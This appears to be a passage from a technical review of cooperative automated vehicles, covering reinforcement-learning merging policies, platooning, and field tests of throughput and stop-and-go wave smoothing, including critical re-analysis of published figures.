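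Away from bottlenecks, staying in lane is often the better choice because there is little to gain from changing. At 12.5% penetration, Mu and colleagues' trained controller makes about 3.6 lane changes per run and the greedy rule makes 0.6, but their calculated capacities differ by only three vehicles per hour. At 50% penetration, they make about 18 and 5 lane changes, and the capacities differ by 25 vehicles per hour. Most of the extra lane changes add almost nothing to capacity. A version of the controller trained with a list of nearby vehicles makes only six, and its capacity is just four vehicles per hour below the full controller's, though its mean speed is 0.2 metres per second lower.

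Changing the reward can remove some of them. With the worth gate off, doubling the weight on $r_c$ cut lane changes per CAV from 1.95 to 1.01 and left the platoon rate almost unchanged. When Mu and colleagues raised the weight on the lane-change penalty from 0.25 to 0.5, lane changes fell from 2.98 to 1.95, but they rose to 2.21 at a weight of 1.0. Some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

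A CAV could also check the traffic before looking for a partner. Heinovski and Dressler describe a strategy by Woo and Skabardonis in which CAVs form platoons only when the local flow and speed suggest that the manoeuvres won't make traffic worse.

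## Vehicles trained to count other drivers' delay

If a CAV's objective gives some weight to another driver's time, it can make room for that driver without a negotiation, a payment or a platoon to join. Researchers usually train such vehicles by reinforcement learning, as Mu and colleagues trained their platoon-seeking controller, but the reward can also include what happens to human drivers.

### Social value orientation

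Psychologists use the term social value orientation (SVO) for the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), which applies the idea to motorway merging, traces it to a ring diagram by Griesinger and colleagues, in which an angle $\phi$ represents each orientation. A vehicle's total reward is then

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\phi .$$

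At 0° the vehicle is purely selfish, at 45° it gives both rewards the same weight, and at 90° it ignores its own.

Suppose a human driver on a ramp will lose 6 seconds unless a CAV on the main road slows down, which would delay the CAV by 1.5 seconds. If reward is time saved, giving way changes the CAV's total reward by $-1.5\cos\phi + 6\sin\phi$. This is positive when $\tan\phi$ exceeds 0.25, so any CAV with an angle above about 14° gives way. If six cars behind the CAV each lose half a second, the net benefit to others falls to 3 seconds and the threshold rises to about 27°. With twelve such cars the net benefit is zero, and a CAV with any angle below 90° keeps going.

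The ratio of the two weights, $\tan\phi$, plays the same role as the politeness factor in MOBIL, where $p=1$ corresponds to $\phi=45°$. But a trained vehicle can also learn to slow down to let somebody in and to plan several seconds ahead. MOBIL does neither, and it applies only when a driver is considering their own lane change.

### Four CAVs and a ramp

The best-known experiments date from 2021 and 2022. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated four CAVs among 20 human-driven vehicles (17% penetration), with one car trying to merge from a ramp. The CAVs share what they observe but not what they intend to do. Each chooses among five actions: accelerate, slow down, move left, move right or carry on.

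Their reward divides the concern for others into two parts:

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + \big(R_{\text{CAV}}\sin\theta + R_{\text{human}}\cos\theta\big)\sin\phi .$$

A second angle, $\theta$, splits the weight given to others between CAVs and human drivers. At 45° the two groups count equally, and at 90° human drivers don't count at all. The formula also divides each human driver's contribution by a power of the distance to that driver, so a car far back in the queue counts for little even if the delay reaches it.

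Training ran for 15,000 simulated episodes (a table of settings gives 10,000), and testing ran for 2,000 new ones with a wider range of starting positions. A human driver on the ramp failed to merge in most tests when the CAVs were selfish, and about as often when the CAVs counted only one another. When the CAVs also counted human drivers, 12.2% of merges failed.

Some of this contrast follows from how the researchers set up the reward. A successful merge earns a bonus that, by their account, has about ten times the influence of the other terms. Selfish CAVs never receive it, and CAVs that count only one another don't receive it when the merging driver is human. The comparison therefore shows that CAVs can learn to produce merges when rewarded for them, but it shows much less about how well they weigh one driver's delay against another's.

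No vehicle may stop, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp, and nearly every failed merge also counts as a crash. The researchers chose starting positions that made merging neither trivial nor impossible, and designed the scene to require all four CAVs. The failure rates therefore apply to difficult merges rather than average ones.

In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues also put a CAV on the ramp. It failed to merge in more than half of its attempts when the CAVs on the main road were selfish, but merged almost every time when they counted other CAVs' delay. Crash rates also depended on the design of the neural network, ranging from 4.8% to 78.9% across four networks in the hardest of 3,000 test episodes. The best network left only 1.0% of merges incomplete.

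Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, added motorway exits, three types of human driver and a safety check that replaces an action likely to cause an imminent collision. These simulations had four CAVs and 18 human-driven vehicles. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) uses the same set-up and compares four altruistic CAVs with one altruist among selfish CAVs:

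| Human drivers | Crashes, one altruist | Crashes, all four altruistic | Average distance, all four altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model | 74.5% | 12.8% | 334 m |
| 2022, aggressive | 24.1% | 0.2% | 397 m |
| 2022, moderate | 17.4% | 0.1% | 354 m |
| 2022, conservative | 2.3% | 0% | 281 m |

The safety check explains part of the improvement. An earlier network without it crashed in 3.1% of runs among aggressive drivers.

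In the 2021 experiment, the average distance rose 25%, from 268.5 metres with one altruist to 334.4 with four. Fewer failed runs could explain this increase without any improvement in traffic flow. If successful runs averaged 347 metres and failed runs 241 in both cases, the difference in failure rates alone would produce both averages. None of these studies counted the vehicles passing a point, so they don't show how much throughput changed.

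### How the alliance forms

All four CAVs run copies of the same network and never agree on a plan. The network learns from one vehicle at a time while the other three keep their current behaviour. After a few updates, all four switch to the new version. Each vehicle learns what works alongside partners that act as it does, and the merge bonus rewards any action that helps with the merge.

In one example from *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, a CAV (the "guide") just behind the merging point slows down and holds back the human drivers behind it. It then moves left to open more space, while the CAVs ahead speed up. Once the ramp car has merged, a human-driven car is blocking the guide's new lane, so the guide moves back to the right and returns to cruising speed.

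Several CAVs can open a gap faster than one because they can widen it from both ends. Suppose the ramp car needs a gap of 45 metres and the one beside it is 20 metres. If the guide slows by 3 metres per second, the gap takes about 8 seconds to open. If the car ahead also speeds up by 2 metres per second, the gap takes 5 seconds. At 24 metres per second, the ramp car would travel 120 metres before the gap is ready instead of 200, which could decide whether it can merge before the ramp ends.

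Toghi and colleagues varied the angle and found the fewest crashes and failed merges somewhere between fully selfish and fully altruistic. They had expected very altruistic vehicles to struggle to learn basic driving. Strongly altruistic guides also held up the traffic behind them for longer, while weakly altruistic ones braked briefly, then accelerated past the merging car.

### Other learned merging policies

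Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, put CAVs on both the ramp and the main road. Each CAV's own reward is

$$r = 200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m .$$

A collision makes $r_c$ equal to −1. The speed term $r_s$ rises from 0 at 10 metres per second to 1 at 30. The headway term $r_h$ is the logarithm of the headway divided by 1.2 seconds, and $r_m$ penalises a vehicle that is still on the ramp near its end. Each CAV is trained on the average reward of itself and its neighbouring CAVs, so a human driver's delay counts only if it affects one of them.

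Averaging the reward over neighbours worked better than averaging it over every CAV on the road. The wider average failed in the densest traffic because it reflected too little of what any one vehicle had done. In medium traffic, with two to four CAVs and two to four human drivers, vehicles using the chosen settings averaged 24.1 metres per second without collisions. Reducing the collision weight from 200 to 10 raised the average speed to 24.8 metres per second, but it also raised the collision rate to 0.1. In the densest traffic, vehicles whose training started from policies learned in lighter traffic reached about 22 metres per second.

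Chen and colleagues say they aim to maximise throughput, but their reward favours long gaps. With natural logarithms, doubling the headway from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds adds 2.8 to the reward, while speed can add at most 1. Long gaps make merging easier and don't reduce throughput on a road with at most 11 vehicles, but they would reduce capacity on a full motorway.

A newer method, *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025), divides the road into the ramp, the merging area and the stretch before it. A roadside unit collects reports from the vehicles and sends the CAVs the queue lengths and each zone's average speed and density. A CAV can then change lanes, set its acceleration, or choose a gap of 5 to 20 metres. The reward includes the average speed of the whole road section and a penalty for queues, so it can reflect delays to drivers the CAV can't see.

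In simulations that also model the radio links, Ibork and colleagues report more successful merges, shorter queues, and better safety and traffic efficiency than with an existing method. But the queue penalty grows with the logarithm of the queue length and then passes through a function that flattens large values. If queues are counted in vehicles, growth from one car to two adds about 0.29 to the penalty before weighting, while growth from 20 to 21 adds about 0.005. The penalty therefore discourages further delay least where the queue is already long.

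### Dependence on the simulated drivers

All these policies learned from simulated drivers. Toghi and colleagues call their 2021 driver model rather conservative, but its time gap is 0.5 seconds, half that of the aggressive driver in Kesting and colleagues' table. These drivers settle about 14 metres apart when travelling at 20 metres per second with a desired speed of 25. They would leave about 42 metres if they had Kesting and colleagues' normal time gap and standstill distance. A car merging from a ramp therefore needs help more often in the simulation than it would among normal drivers.

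The aggressive drivers in the 2022 study are more extreme, accepting a lane change that makes the driver behind brake at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can brake on a dry road. Valiente and colleagues found that the benefit of altruism grew with the drivers' aggressiveness, so results for these drivers probably overstate the benefit on a real motorway.

CAVs trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these CAVs had learned to rely on human drivers to give way. Training among moderate drivers or a mixture of types carried over better, and policies learned for merging also worked for exits. Varied training is thus a partial answer, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't learn any of their driver types from real driving data.

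Chen and colleagues' safety check has a related weakness. It predicts human drivers with the IDM and MOBIL, which, apart from some random noise, are the same formulas that control the simulated humans. Real drivers would be harder to predict.

Recordings of real drivers offer some support for the assumption that drivers on the main road will do little to help those merging. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) estimates drivers' social preferences when one vehicle turns left across another's path. It finds that drivers going straight are nearly selfish when they have right of way, while those turning left tend to be more cooperative. Motorway traffic also normally has priority over traffic from a ramp, though drivers may behave differently there than at a junction.

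A CAV could instead estimate each driver's orientation as it drives. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) does this in a simulated merge between one CAV and one human driver, and adjusts the CAV's objective to match. Valiente and colleagues argue that such estimates are almost impossible in a short encounter. But Fang and colleagues' adaptive potential game improved its success rate by updating its estimates during each encounter, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic, at least when the real drivers resemble the model.

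### Slowing drivers who have not agreed

An altruistic CAV may help one person by holding up several others. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) says that the vehicles must, when necessary, "shape the behavior of human drivers". The drivers behind a guide vehicle haven't agreed to this and may not be able to see why it is braking on a clear road, so one could reasonably call this manipulation.

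Toghi and colleagues reply that human drivers and CAVs both travel further on average than they do with selfish CAVs. The slowdown also fades as it moves back through traffic, because the gaps between vehicles can absorb some of it. A human driver who brakes to let somebody in delays those behind in the same way.

The argument from average distance is weaker than it looks because most of the simulated merges with selfish CAVs end in a crash, and almost any delay that prevents a crash is worthwhile. If the ramp car could have merged safely a few seconds later, the drivers behind the guide might lose more than the ramp car gains. An average also hides losses to individual drivers. A fairer test would measure the delay to each driver held back, in traffic where the ramp car has other chances to merge.

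Real drivers might also tailgate the guide or overtake it in anger. Toghi and colleagues note that people tend to drive differently around autonomous vehicles, and they question models built without such vehicles present. But their simulated human drivers follow the IDM and MOBIL, which describe ordinary human traffic.

### Selfish vehicles among considerate ones

If some vehicles reliably give way, others can take advantage of them. In the earlier example, giving way delays a vehicle by 1.5 seconds and saves the merging driver 6. Suppose every vehicle is on the ramp as often as on the main road, and a share $x$ of vehicles are considerate and always give way, while the rest are selfish and never do. Over one encounter in each role, a considerate vehicle gains $6x-1.5$ seconds on average and a selfish one gains $6x$. Every vehicle therefore gains 4.5 seconds if all are considerate and nothing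 if none are. But an owner saves 1.5 seconds by choosing the selfish setting, whatever the others do.

The simulations by Buckman and colleagues gave similar results, with no significant change in average speed overall. As more drivers became considerate, the selfish ones travelled faster, while the considerate ones' speed changed little. Drivers who wanted to go fast were also affected more than slow ones, who had less use for the space others made. In a smaller set of runs at twice the density, cooperation consistently slowed traffic, possibly because nobody had room to use the gaps.

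This is consistent with the large gains at ramps. Buckman and colleagues simulated ordinary motorway driving, where a selfish driver slows others a little, while Toghi and colleagues simulated merges that usually fail without help. Altruism probably helps most at a few difficult places, and a CAV could use a larger angle there than elsewhere.

There are several possible defences against exploitation, each with a drawback:

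- CAVs could be considerate only towards other CAVs. Selfish human drivers would gain nothing, but in the 2021 experiments most human drivers on the ramp then failed to merge.
- A smaller angle would limit the losses. At 20°, a CAV gives way only if others gain at least 2.7 times what it loses. Selfish vehicles would still benefit without returning the favour.
- Regulators could require the same setting in every CAV. Toghi and colleagues assume that all CAVs have the same orientation, but Valiente and colleagues expect different manufacturers to use different policies. The crash rates with a single altruist show how badly a mixture can perform when a merge needs several vehicles.
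- Drivers could pay for the space, as in Lin and colleagues' scheme, which would compensate considerate vehicles but bring back the need for an agreement.

As in Fang and colleagues' tests, the simulated human drivers don't learn, so the simulations can't show which defence would work. Real drivers who meet the same considerate CAVs every morning might even start giving way in return.

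## Throughput tests with physical vehicles

Simulated cars always respond as their formulas prescribe, so a throughput gain measured with real vehicles is more convincing, but few researchers have measured one. PATH's motorway tests and the 2026 field test of the adaptive potential game used full-size cars but did not measure traffic flow. Most of the evidence on flow comes from a fleet of toy-sized cars and from small groups of full-size cars on closed tracks. Larger fleets have driven in live traffic, where any effect on flow is much harder to detect.

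### Sixteen miniature cars and a blocked lane

Hyldmar and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built 16 miniature cars from 1:24 models of a Range Rover, at about \$76 each. The cars drove round an indoor two-lane loop about 16 metres long, with a desired speed of 0.4 metres per second. They started evenly spaced, and one car stopped 20 seconds into each 200-second run.

In the egocentric runs, which combined the IDM and MOBIL, the cars behind the stopped one had to wait for a gap in the other lane, and the queue grew to five cars. In the cooperative runs, cars stopped only briefly and no lasting queue formed.

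The position that a cooperative car announces before a lane change acts as a virtual copy of the car. Others within range react to the copy more strongly when the lane change is more urgent. The copy has a weight

$$w = \min\big(1,\ \kappa\,(c-s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the gap between the real car and the vehicle ahead of it, $c$ is the communication range of 2 metres and $\kappa$ is a constant. The weight therefore rises as the car approaches the obstacle. A car behind the copy works out how it would accelerate if the copy were real, multiplies the result by $w$, and uses it if it is lower than the acceleration it would otherwise choose. A car in front of the copy raises its desired speed from $v_0$ to

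$$v_0\left(1 + w\,\frac{c-d}{c}\right),$$

where $d$ is its distance from the copy.

If $\kappa$ is 1 per metre and the car that needs to change lanes is 1.5 metres behind the stopped car, $w$ is 0.5. A follower that would brake at 0.4 m/s² behind a real vehicle then brakes at 0.2 m/s² behind the copy. A car half a metre ahead of the copy raises its desired speed from 0.4 to 0.55 m/s. Once the gap to the stopped car falls to 1 metre, the followers treat the copy as a real vehicle.

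Hyldmar and colleagues ran both policies with normal and aggressive settings. The aggressive settings double the maximum acceleration and halve the advantage a car needs before it changes lanes.

| Settings | Egocentric (cars per second) | Cooperative (cars per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.245 ± 0.036 | 0.330 ± 0.038 | 35% |
| Aggressive | 0.277 ± 0.045 | 0.393 ± 0.211 | 42% |

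The University of Cambridge's press release *Can cars talk to each other?* gives a throughput gain of 45% for the aggressive settings, but the published averages work out to 42%. It also says the stopped car signals to all the others, whereas in the paper the messages come from cars that want to change lanes.

The 42% is the weaker result. The standard deviation of its cooperative average is more than half the average, and about five times the standard deviations of the other three. The paper describes one run of each combination, so the deviations presumably show how much the flow varied within a run. They don't show how much a repeat run would have differed.

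The driving formulas needed some changes to work on physical cars. A car 10 centimetres behind a stopped one had no room to steer around it, so Hyldmar and colleagues added up to 24 centimetres to the standstill distance behind slow vehicles. Lane changes also took time, during which the cars in both lanes had to react to the car changing lanes. Neither problem appears in a simulation where cars switch lanes instantly.

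With the extra distance included, cars that follow the IDM at these settings can send at most about 0.28 cars per second through one lane in steady traffic, and only one lane was open beside the stopped car. The aggressive egocentric cars had almost reached that limit. The cooperative cars exceeded it, averaging 0.393, so they must have done more than merge in an orderly way. Higher desired speeds probably account for part of the excess, but even if every car doubled its desired speed, the most the rule permits, the limit would rise only to about 0.34. Some cars may also have squeezed past with smaller gaps than normal, since the cooperative cars had a looser braking limit for merging, or the excess may partly reflect how the researchers averaged the flow.

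The cars did very little of the computation themselves. A motion-capture system measured their positions 100 times a second, and a workstation ran a planning program for each car and sent it motor commands by radio. The "messages" between cars were data that these programs shared, so the experiment did not test radio links between vehicles or sensors with blind spots.

The throughput comparison included no human drivers. In a separate test, a person drove one car by joystick among ten automated ones in cooperative mode. According to the press release, the automated cars gave way when the person drove aggressively, but neither account reports throughput for that test.

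### Three full-size cars and a virtual junction

In a city, short gaps between vehicles are most useful at traffic lights. *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* reports a simulated network of 16 junctions in which queues discharged two or three times as fast. The network could therefore take two or three times the traffic without longer delays or any change to the signals. The simulation leaves open whether real cars can keep close together while they accelerate from a standstill.

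*Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (Smith, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of platooning with three cars at a Hyundai-Kia proving ground in California. Each car's controller plans the car's motion for the next two seconds, carries out the first step and replans ten times a second. It also transmits the planned speeds. The followers aim for a 6-metre gap at every speed, unlike CACC cars, whose gap grows with speed. On the track they stayed within about a metre of that target.

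A setting called the trust horizon determines how much of the forecast a follower relies on. Beyond the horizon, the follower assumes that the car ahead will brake as hard as it can until it stops. With a horizon of zero, the car effectively ignores the messages and has to leave a larger gap. The zero setting is an unusually clean baseline because the cars and the controller stay the same and only the use of the forecasts changes.

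Smith and colleagues estimated throughput from the times at which the first and last cars cleared the far side of a junction:

$$q \approx 3600\,\frac{N-1}{t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of cars. On the test track the junction was virtual, a stretch of road marked off in the data afterwards.

| Test | Forecasts ignored (vehicles per hour) | Forecasts used (vehicles per hour) | Gain |
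|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first junction | 2,150 | 4,336 | 102% |
| Simulation, second junction | 2,157 | 4,336 | 101% |
| Simulation, fourth junction, behind a slower car | 1,711 | 2,478 | 45% |
| Test track, virtual junction | 2,731 | 4,463 | 63% |

In a project presentation, Arcak, one of the researchers, had set the aim of at least doubling a junction's capacity. The simulated platoon achieved this on an open road, but the real cars did not when measured against this baseline. The same 4,463 vehicles per hour would be a gain of almost 150% over human drivers who leave at 2-second headways, or 1,800 vehicles per hour. However, that gain would include the effects of everything else the automated controller does, not only those of the messages.

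Each hourly rate from the track test is calculated from two headways. The last car cleared the junction 1.6 seconds after the first when the followers used the forecasts, and 2.6 seconds after when they did not. An error of a tenth of a second in the shorter interval would change the estimate by about 6%. The formula also leaves out the time the leader needs to get moving, because timing starts when the leader clears the junction. With 4.5-metre cars and 6-metre gaps, 4,463 vehicles per hour implies a speed of about 13 metres per second, which a car accelerating at 2 m/s² takes 6.5 seconds to reach. A rate measured over a whole green phase would be lower, particularly for a platoon of only three.

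The gain also depends on trusting the forecasts. In Smith and colleagues' worst case, the car ahead brakes at 5.1 m/s² and the follower at only 3.2 m/s². From 13 m/s, the follower needs almost 10 metres more to stop than the car ahead, so a 6-metre gap is too short. They say that a reasonable increase in throughput requires accepting this risk.

The fourth simulated junction is the closest case in the table to mixed traffic, because a slower car without the system was ahead of the platoon. The flow with forecasts was more than 40% lower than on the open road, since a platoon can close its own gaps but can't go faster than the car in front.

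### Platoons on public roads

Smith and colleagues then took the three cars to Live Oak Avenue in Arcadia, California, in February 2020, according to *CPS TTP Option Synergy Traffic Operating System for Smart Cities*. The route was 2.45 kilometres long, and its eight traffic lights broadcast their timings. The platoon never split, so the leader had to check that the last car could also get through before the light changed. Video shows the platoon setting off as soon as the light turned green and crossing with its cars closer together than those of nearby human drivers. The researchers give no flow figure for the public road.

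A larger test had already taken place in the Netherlands in September 2018. Calvert and van Arem (2020), in *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction*, report 34 runs with up to seven Toyota Priuses on a provincial road near Schiphol airport. The road is about 12 kilometres long and has five signal-controlled junctions. Professional test drivers drove in groups of three or seven, either manually, with ACC, or with CACC. In some runs, the platoon could request a longer green light. The public did not know about the test, and the cars looked ordinary from outside.

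With CACC, the cars kept a time gap of 0.6 seconds plus 5 metres. The extra distance was a condition of the test and reduces the benefit. At 70 km/h, the speed limit near most of the junctions, it increases the headway of a 4.5-metre car from about 0.83 to 1.09 seconds. A capacity forecast based on the 0.6-second setting alone would be too high for cars that also keep the extra 5 metres.

The cars also spent much of the time out of formation. In the three-car runs, the followers used CACC behind another test car 76% of the time. In the seven-car runs, the share fell to 52%, mostly because other drivers cut in. Long platoons broke into shorter ones that could continue and sometimes rejoined at a red light.

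Calvert and van Arem could not show any gain in traffic flow. Travel times were consistently shorter with CACC and green extensions than with manual driving, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were too few equipped cars to affect the road as a whole, and the junctions limited traffic flow more than the stretches between them did. The signals adapted their timing to the traffic, which made their countdowns unreliable. The test cars were also almost never first in the queue, so an early warning of the green light helped them little.

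### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest test, the MegaVanderTest, was designed instead to smooth the stop-and-go waves that run back through dense traffic. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium put 100 automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars spread out among the human drivers and did not form platoons or follow at short gaps. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* lists four universities as members (Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Temple and Rutgers-Camden), working with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department.

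*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a two-layer system in which the test cars cooperated through a server. A central speed planner combines commercial traffic data with reports from the cars and sends them speed targets over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car uses the factory sensors and adjusts the speed by overriding the factory cruise control. A car can therefore slow down well before it reaches a jam that another car has reported. The fleet ran several kinds of controller, including some trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes those.

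Suppose the car ahead alternates between 30 seconds at 10 metres per second and 30 seconds at 2. An automated car that holds the average speed, 6 metres per second, falls back by 120 metres in the fast half and closes that distance in the slow half. The drivers behind it can then travel at the same steady speed. This requires a long gap, whereas vehicles in a platoon keep their gaps short.

Smoothing traffic does not necessarily raise throughput. If density and mean speed stay the same, the same number of vehicles pass, but they brake less. At a given density, throughput rises only if mean speed rises, for example because drivers no longer lose time restarting from a near stop.

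A closed-track experiment gives some idea of how often that happens. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), one automated car drove among human drivers on a circular track. The set-up followed an earlier experiment with 22 cars on a 260-metre circle, where waves appeared without any bottleneck. The researchers compared the traffic before and after they switched on the smoothing controller:

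| Experiment | Change in standard deviation of speed | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| A | −80.8% | +14.1% |
| B | −49.5% | +9.8% |
| C | −54.7% | −2.5% |

In experiment C, the wave reduced throughput by 18.8% and raised fuel consumption by 63.8%. The controller then more than halved the variation in speed but recovered none of the lost throughput. Throughput therefore has to be measured by counting vehicles rather than inferred from smoother traffic, even on a track where nobody can overtake or change lanes.

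### What one car did to a wave

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes during the morning rush hour of 16 November. Its controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

$$a = \min(a_{\text{safe}},\ a_{\text{target}},\ a_{\text{MPC}}).$$

The first, $a_{\text{safe}}$, keeps the car slow enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second adjusts the speed towards a target from the central planner. Without a connection, the target comes from the average speed of the vehicle ahead over roughly one wave. The third anticipates the movements of the vehicle ahead and brakes as gently as safety allows.

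Cameras along 4.2 miles (6.8 kilometres) of the road tracked every vehicle. Hayat and colleagues compared the speeds of the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 with those of the cars behind it, in the same lane and during the same wave:

| Stretch behind the automated car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
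| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The paper's introduction claims a 50% reduction in variance over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the detailed results show this only up to about 600 metres. The ring-track experiment used standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. A 52% reduction in variance corresponds to a 31% reduction in standard deviation, less than the 50% to 81% on the ring track. This is still impressive for one car on a four-lane motorway where other drivers could change lanes around it.

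At 50 vehicles per kilometre, a plausible density for a congested lane, a 600-metre stretch holds 30 vehicles. Continuous smoothing would require about one controlled car in 30 in every lane, or 3%. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic in the test, so there may have been just enough of them in some places and too few in others.

The comparison covers a single wave, and its baseline is the traffic ahead of the car rather than the same traffic without it, so the cars behind might have met a weaker wave anyway. That is less likely because Hayat and colleagues also plotted a lane with no automated car, and the wave there continued through the whole section. The controller could only engage above 20 miles per hour. If it disengaged in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand, helped by a researcher who read them off a screen. The paper reports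 neither fuel consumption nor throughput.

### Fuel, density and the missing count

The fuel result for the wider test is less firmly established. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. That would exceed the project's goal of at least 10%, but the goal was for motorway traffic as a whole. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project calculates fuel use from each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Nobody measured the fuel that the surrounding drivers burned, so the reported savings depend on how accurate these calculations are.

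A later study, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses nine weeks of camera data from the same road in 2024. The data include more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories and provide a much broader sample of waves than one week could. The study estimates how much smoothing could reduce emissions, but it does not measure how much the 100 cars reduced them in 2022.

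*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a page by a member of the project team, describes two objectives, to smooth traffic waves and to raise the flow through bottlenecks by controlling how densely vehicles arrive. It reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall, and by 52% at bottlenecks while congestion was forming. These figures don't show whether flow rose. If density falls by 8%, mean speed has to rise by almost 9% to keep the flow constant. Density also falls when fewer people drive, and the page does not explain how well its comparison accounts for demand.

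*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* introduces the project's companion papers, published together in February 2025. None of the results described above includes a count of vehicles passing a bottleneck with and without the controlled cars, though the cameras recorded the vehicles needed for such a count, at least on the stretch they cover. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the team, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but would make journeys steadier and save fuel.

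### What scale, closed roads and live traffic can settle

Miniature cars let researchers study a dense crowd of interacting vehicles, which would be expensive and dangerous at full size. They can show whether a cooperation rule works at all, but the percentage gains are unlikely to carry over to real roads, because the cars accelerate far too quickly for their size. At the normal maximum acceleration, a Cambridge car needs 16 centimetres to reach its desired speed from rest, less than its own length. Scaled up by 24, that speed is 9.6 metres per second. A real car that accelerates at 1.4 m/s² needs about 33 metres, more than six car lengths, to reach it. Pulling out of a queue into moving traffic is therefore much harder on a real road, and the other drivers have to make more room or wait longer.

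A closed track with full-size cars removes that objection and lets researchers repeat a run with one setting changed. Smith and colleagues' test is good evidence that speed forecasts let three real cars leave a junction at headways of about 0.8 seconds. It can't show what happens when a human driver is third in the queue, or when another vehicle pulls into the gap before the platoon closes it.

Live traffic includes those people, but at present the gain from platooning is too small to measure. In the running example at 2% penetration, one vehicle in 2,500 is a CAV that happens to follow another CAV, which raises capacity by about 0.01%. Even at 10% penetration, the gain is only about 0.3%. If the peak flow at a bottleneck varies by 5% from one morning to the next, detecting a 1% gain would take roughly 200 mornings with the CAVs and 200 without them. A five-day test could detect only a very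 large effect.

Researchers could get round this by keeping the cars together. At 20 metres per second, 100 cars take 196 seconds to pass a detector if each takes up 39.2 metres of road, and 146 seconds if each takes up 29.2 metres. With a fleet as large as the one in Nashville, researchers could measure that difference in a few passes along a single lane, with real drivers free to cut in. Counting the vehicles in all lanes at the same time would show whether other traffic benefited from the road space the fleet saved.

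## Merges, cut-ins and lost messages

On a uniform lane, every CAV can settle at its target gap, but on a motorway vehicles also join and leave at ramps. Suppose four lanes each carry 2,470 vehicles per hour, the ceiling for 1.0-second gaps in the running example, and a ramp adds another 1,000 per hour. Beyond the ramp, each lane would have to carry 2,720, which exceeds the ceiling, so a queue forms. Traffic usually leaves a queue at a lower rate than the road carried before the queue formed, which is called the capacity drop. A road's throughput therefore depends on its worst bottleneck and on whether traffic breaks down there. When gaps are short, more vehicles arrive at the bottleneck, and those that have to change lanes have less room.

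### A long platoon beside a ramp

Liu, Kan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, simulated platoons of up to ten 5-metre cars with an average desired speed of 30 metres per second. At that speed, the average gap of 0.72 seconds between cars in a platoon is about 22 metres, and the 1.5-second gap between platoons is 45 metres. A full platoon is then about 245 metres long, so the larger gaps come only about every 290 metres.

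A ramp car travelling at 25 metres per second reaches the end of a 250-metre acceleration lane in 10 seconds. Only 50 metres of main-road traffic pass it in that time, so it may be alongside a single platoon the whole way. If it squeezes between two members, it has about 8 metres in front and 8 behind, or just over a quarter of a second each. The car behind and those following it then have to brake. If the ramp car waits instead, it slows down or stops, and then needs a much longer gap to enter safely.

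### A human driver cuts in

At 20 metres per second in the running example, CAVs in a platoon drive 24.2 metres apart. A human driver who moves into the middle of that gap leaves 9.6 metres on each side. The CAV behind no longer receives messages from the car directly ahead, so it switches to ACC, which needs a gap of 34.2 metres. The human driver also wants 34.2 metres ahead. The CAV behind must drop back 49.2 metres, which takes about 25 seconds at 2 metres per second below the platoon's speed. The CAVs behind it slow down too, but they can keep their short gaps and continue as a second platoon.

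Once the gaps have settled, the human-driven car takes up 39.2 metres, as it would in any other lane, and the lasting loss is the extra 10 metres behind it. The disturbance while the gaps open can matter more. When the human driver leaves again, the platoon has 49.2 metres to close, and the CAV must first identify its new leader. CACCu, the method that cooperates with a connected car two places ahead, is a partial remedy for cut-ins. Mu and colleagues assume in their 2025 study that identifying that car takes twice as long as identifying the one directly ahead, which takes 4.5 seconds on average. The CAV would therefore be without cooperation for about 9 seconds after a cut-in.

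### A lost message

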